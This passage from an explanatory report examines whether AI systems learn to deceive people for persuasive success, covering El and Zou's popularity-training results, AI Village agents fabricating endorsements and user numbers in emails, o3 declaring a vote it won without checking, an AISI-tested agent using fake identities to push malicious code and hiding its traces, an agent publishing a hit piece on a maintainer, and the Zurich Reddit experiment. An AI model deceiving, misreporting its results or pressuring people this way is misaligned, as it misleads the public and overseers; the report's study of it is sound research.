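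In the paper's best-known results, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The engagement and vote gains measure how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose above 50 per cent, not changes in the number of likes or ballots. A gain of 7.5 therefore means that the audience chose the trained model's post 57.5 per cent of the time.

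The figures for disinformation are relative increases, which mean little without the starting rates. A rise of 188.6 per cent could take false posts from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, or from 30 in 100 to 87 in 100.

| Task | Model and training method | Win rate against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
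| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
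| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |

The increase of 188.6 per cent was from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. GPT-4o flagged a smaller share of Llama's posts as they became more popular, but still a larger share than of Qwen's. The election result in the paper's summary combines figures from two models. The 4.9-point gain in votes was Llama's, while the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation was from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's own rise in disinformation was slightly larger, at 26.2 per cent, so the mismatch does not exaggerate the problem.

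Chance could explain some of these changes. The rise in Qwen's flagged posts under text feedback is about four standard errors by the formula from the charity example, far too large to be due to chance. The 22.3 per cent rise in flagged speeches, from about 58 to 71 in 1,024, is only about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in nearly one test in four. All four election rates rose, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

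El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, whose personas had only an age, a sex, an income and similar details. The trained models again became more popular, but the share of flagged speeches did not change on average, and flagged posts rose in only one of the four combinations of model and method. El and Zou accept that the effect on disinformation depends on how the audience is described. Populist language in the speeches increased with both audiences, so it is a more reliable side effect of this training than invented numbers are.

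Most of the models' improvement must have come from something other than falsehoods, such as livelier writing. Qwen's win rate for posts rose by 7.5 points, while the share of flagged posts rose by 3.1 points. Even if every extra flagged post had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these posts would account for less than half the gain. In the one task that El and Zou tested on people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent), but training had added only about 3 misleading pitches per 1,000.

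The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the prediction. Training for popularity sometimes made a model's messages less accurate, even when the model was told to be truthful. When it did, a few more messages in every hundred were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people showed a similarly small loss of accuracy.

Averages like these could miss a model that tells falsehoods only to vulnerable people, as models did when Williams and Carroll trained them on simulated users' feedback. El and Zou's models could not single anyone out because they wrote one message for all 20 personas, but a fundraising agent that writes to each donor separately could.

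Some companies already restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. An operator who trains an open model doesn't need a company's approval.

### The AI Village's emails

The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. On 20 October 2025, the staff gave them the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". The agents built a website that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and then tried to get charities to use it. A later goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents could not get far with either goal unless people responded.

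Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Many of the false claims about the benefits website began when Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread a refusal from Heifer International, a charity. It took the polite tone as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the website, and told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. The agents then exaggerated the claim over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director at Heifer had tested the website, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1, which had received a separate refusal and understood it correctly, eventually claimed that Heifer was deploying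 the website globally.

The false claims in the agents' emails about the puzzle game did not come from such a misunderstanding. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers and testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game. Most of the agents started out accurate and began making things up after five to ten emails.

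Tekofsky declines to call any of this lying. The Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, and its staff had found no case of a model lying after stating an intention to lie in its written reasoning. Tekofsky suggests that the agents held contradictory beliefs without noticing. Opus 4.1's memory, for example, contained both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of an endorsement.

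Most of these falsehoods look more like error or indifference to truth than deliberate deception. Sonnet 4.5's first claim about Heifer looks like an error. The user numbers are better evidence of indifference, because 3.7 Sonnet noted in its reasoning only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance" and didn't mention where they might come from. Opus 4.1 is the hardest case to classify because its notes contained both the correct facts, which would normally point to deception, and a teammate's false version.

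The agents learned almost nothing from people's reactions. When a day passed without replies, they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines and cited Heifer as an endorsement, according to *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), an account of the project on AI Digest's own website. They had no evidence that the endorsement made anyone more likely to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, which repeats the disputed claim that Heifer had reviewed the website.

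Almost nobody replied, so success can't explain why the false claims persisted. More likely, the agents were imitating the promotional emails in their training data, which often boast of endorsements and user numbers. If so, a system may start out making false claims before any score has rewarded it for doing so.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, sent only truthful emails. But it sent just seven, too few to establish that it would have stayed accurate, given how long some of the Claude agents took to start making false claims. OpenAI's GPT-5 also sent seven, some of which contained the claim about Heifer and made-up endorsements. The staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

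In another incident in the Village, OpenAI's o3 had taken charge of organising an event, and human viewers asked for a public vote on whether it should remain leader. When they asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without checking the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then checked them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. An agent that reports its own results can therefore appear to succeed without persuading anyone, much like the contractors who mislead their clients about a campaign's reach.

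### The AI Village's study of people

For an earlier goal, the Village's agents were asked to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. They chose to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. In principle, an agent could use the same skills to test which false message works best.

*Research Robots*, by Tekofsky, describes how the agents planned an experiment well but carried it out badly. Opus 4.1 proposed 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, although the agents had no budget and no way to meet anyone in person. After 30 hours of work over two weeks, they had recruited 39 people, mostly through emails and a Twitter post. But Opus 4.1's survey left out the experimental condition, so there were no groups to compare and no way to tell whether anything had changed people's answers.

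The agents also made false promises in this project. Their early materials offered participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which they could provide. Staff stepped in because they were worried about misleading volunteers. According to AI Digest, they pointed out, for example, that answers would not be confidential because the Village is public, and the agents then rewrote their materials to warn people of this. The agents dropped the confidentiality promise once they had the correct facts, which suggests it was a mistake. GPT-5 also wrote a survey that promised payment and mentioned an ethics board, but it never shared the survey.

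### Agents that put pressure on software maintainers

In 2026, two agents pressured volunteers who maintain free software. These volunteers decide whether to accept changes to a program's code, so an agent needs their approval to get its code included.

In July, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing created fake identities to press a real maintainer into approving malicious code, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

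The other case began in February, when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because he did not want contributions from AI agents.

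It is uncertain how independently the agent acted. Its anonymous operator later came forward, called the project a "social experiment" and apologised to Shambaugh. According to The Decoder, he said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. That would make the attack the agent's own work, but he has an obvious reason to deny involvement. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) lists the incident with the word "allegedly". 404 Media warned that people exaggerate what such agents do, and that some apparent AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from humans.

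Research on similar agents gives another reason for caution. MJ Rathbun appeared to run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. That same month, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found that people had started most of the agents' actions. The agents very rarely used the software's features for acting alone and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. This does not show that a person wrote or requested the blog post, since MJ Rathbun's operator could have set up his agent to do more by itself.

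Even if the agent acted alone, the case is weak evidence of fabrication, because calling someone a gatekeeper is an unfair opinion rather than an invented fact. It is better evidence that an agent may respond to a refusal by publicly pressuring the person who refused. Such pressure could do harm even if the accusations persuade no one, as Schroeder and colleagues' concern about harassment suggests.

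### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The closest human-run case is a University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written replies and counted the deltas they received. Readers did not know they were in a study.

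The researchers' summary of their results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the system worked:

1. A model selected posts that needed no knowledge of recent events.
2. The system assigned each post at random to one of three conditions.
3. In one condition, a model read the user's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Language models wrote 16 possible replies.
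5. Another model compared the replies in pairs until one was left.
6. A researcher reviewed the winning reply, and an account posted it after a delay that was typically about 15 minutes.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others had since disappeared from the forum.

| Who or what wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
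| AI with inferred personal details | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas in the past | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI replies did much better than the average human reply, and the personalised ones had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of the forum's most experienced persuaders. Adding personal details made no clear difference, as in the larger studies with paid participants. The model trained to imitate messages that had worked before did worst of the three.

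The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between the three AI conditions, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI writers. Dropping the deleted posts may also have raised the success rates, if users were more likely to delete a post when nobody had convinced them. A delta is a public acknowledgement that someone has reconsidered at least part of a view, and the experiment did not test whether the change lasted.

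The model wrote many of the replies as an invented person. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 657 of the 1,532 comments (43 per cent) claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or an experience. Practically all these claims were false, because a language model wrote the comments.

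Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model for the labelling, checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. The archive may also be incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. A more serious gap is that the archive does not identify which comments belonged to which condition. Nobody can therefore use it to learn what a propagandist would most want to know, which is whether replies with an invented identity earned more deltas than replies without one.

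It is also unclear how far the models invented these people without being told to. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, at least some were instructed to disregard ethical implications, but that is not an instruction to pose as a trauma counsellor. The researchers had a chance to stop each comment, so they approved the identities even if the models came up with them. They said their review ensured that nothing harmful or unethical appeared, and their summary did not mention the invented identities.

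The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers had finished posting. Users and moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed automation, and that the researchers had profiled people and impersonated trauma victims. Some also doubted that the researchers could tell whether the users they persuaded were human. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts.

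The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, called the experiment unethical and said that the researchers had failed the people they may have manipulated. The researchers justified the experiment by saying that earlier studies used paid participants who knew someone was watching them. That is a weakness of those studies, but it doesn't explain why the accounts had to claim to be assault survivors.

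### Which links have been observed

The table compares these cases against the four links.

| Case | Did success depend on people's reactions? | Did AI make false claims without being told to? | Who measured the reactions? | Did the results change later messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou's training experiment | Yes, but the people were simulated | Yes, though training did not always increase them | The researchers' program | Yes, through training |
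| AI Village emails | Largely | Yes | The agents looked for replies but compared nothing | Follow-ups became more urgent after silence |
| AI Village study of people | Partly, since it needed volunteers | Yes, in promises to participants | The agents, in a survey with no comparison group | No |
| AISI's security test | Partly, since the agent sought a maintainer's approval | Yes, through fake identities | The agent saw a public challenge to its code | Yes, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
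| MJ Rathbun | Partly, since it needed a maintainer's approval | Unclear | The agent saw the rejection | It published an attack |
| Reddit experiment | Yes | Unclear, because the full instructions are not known | The researchers | No |

None of these cases shows an agent completing the whole chain with real people. El and Zou's experiment comes closest, but their program did the measuring and revising, and the models did not have to plan anything. The agent in AISI's test tried and failed to deceive a real person, and it adapted when its code was challenged in public. However, it used its fake identities to get code approved, not to find out which deception worked best. The test conditions were also unusual, with some safety filters switched off, and AISI does not know whether the agent treated the maintainer as a real person or part of the exercise.

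Fabrication is the best-supported link, because false claims appeared in several unrelated projects where nobody had asked for them. Deliberate measurement is the weakest, because although the Village's agents wrote hundreds of false or doubtful messages, there is no sign that they sent one version to some people and a different version to others. This may reflect their circumstances more than their abilities. They could not have learned which claim worked from a few dozen delivered emails and a handful of replies. The charity in the invented example needed thousands of recipients per appeal to be confident.

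An agent with a real mailing list would have far more feedback to learn from. Researchers could record every message and switch between scoring the agent on donations and on accuracy, to see whether it makes more false claims when it is scored on donations. They would need donors who had agreed to take part, or they would be experimenting on people without their consent, as the Zurich researchers did with Reddit users.
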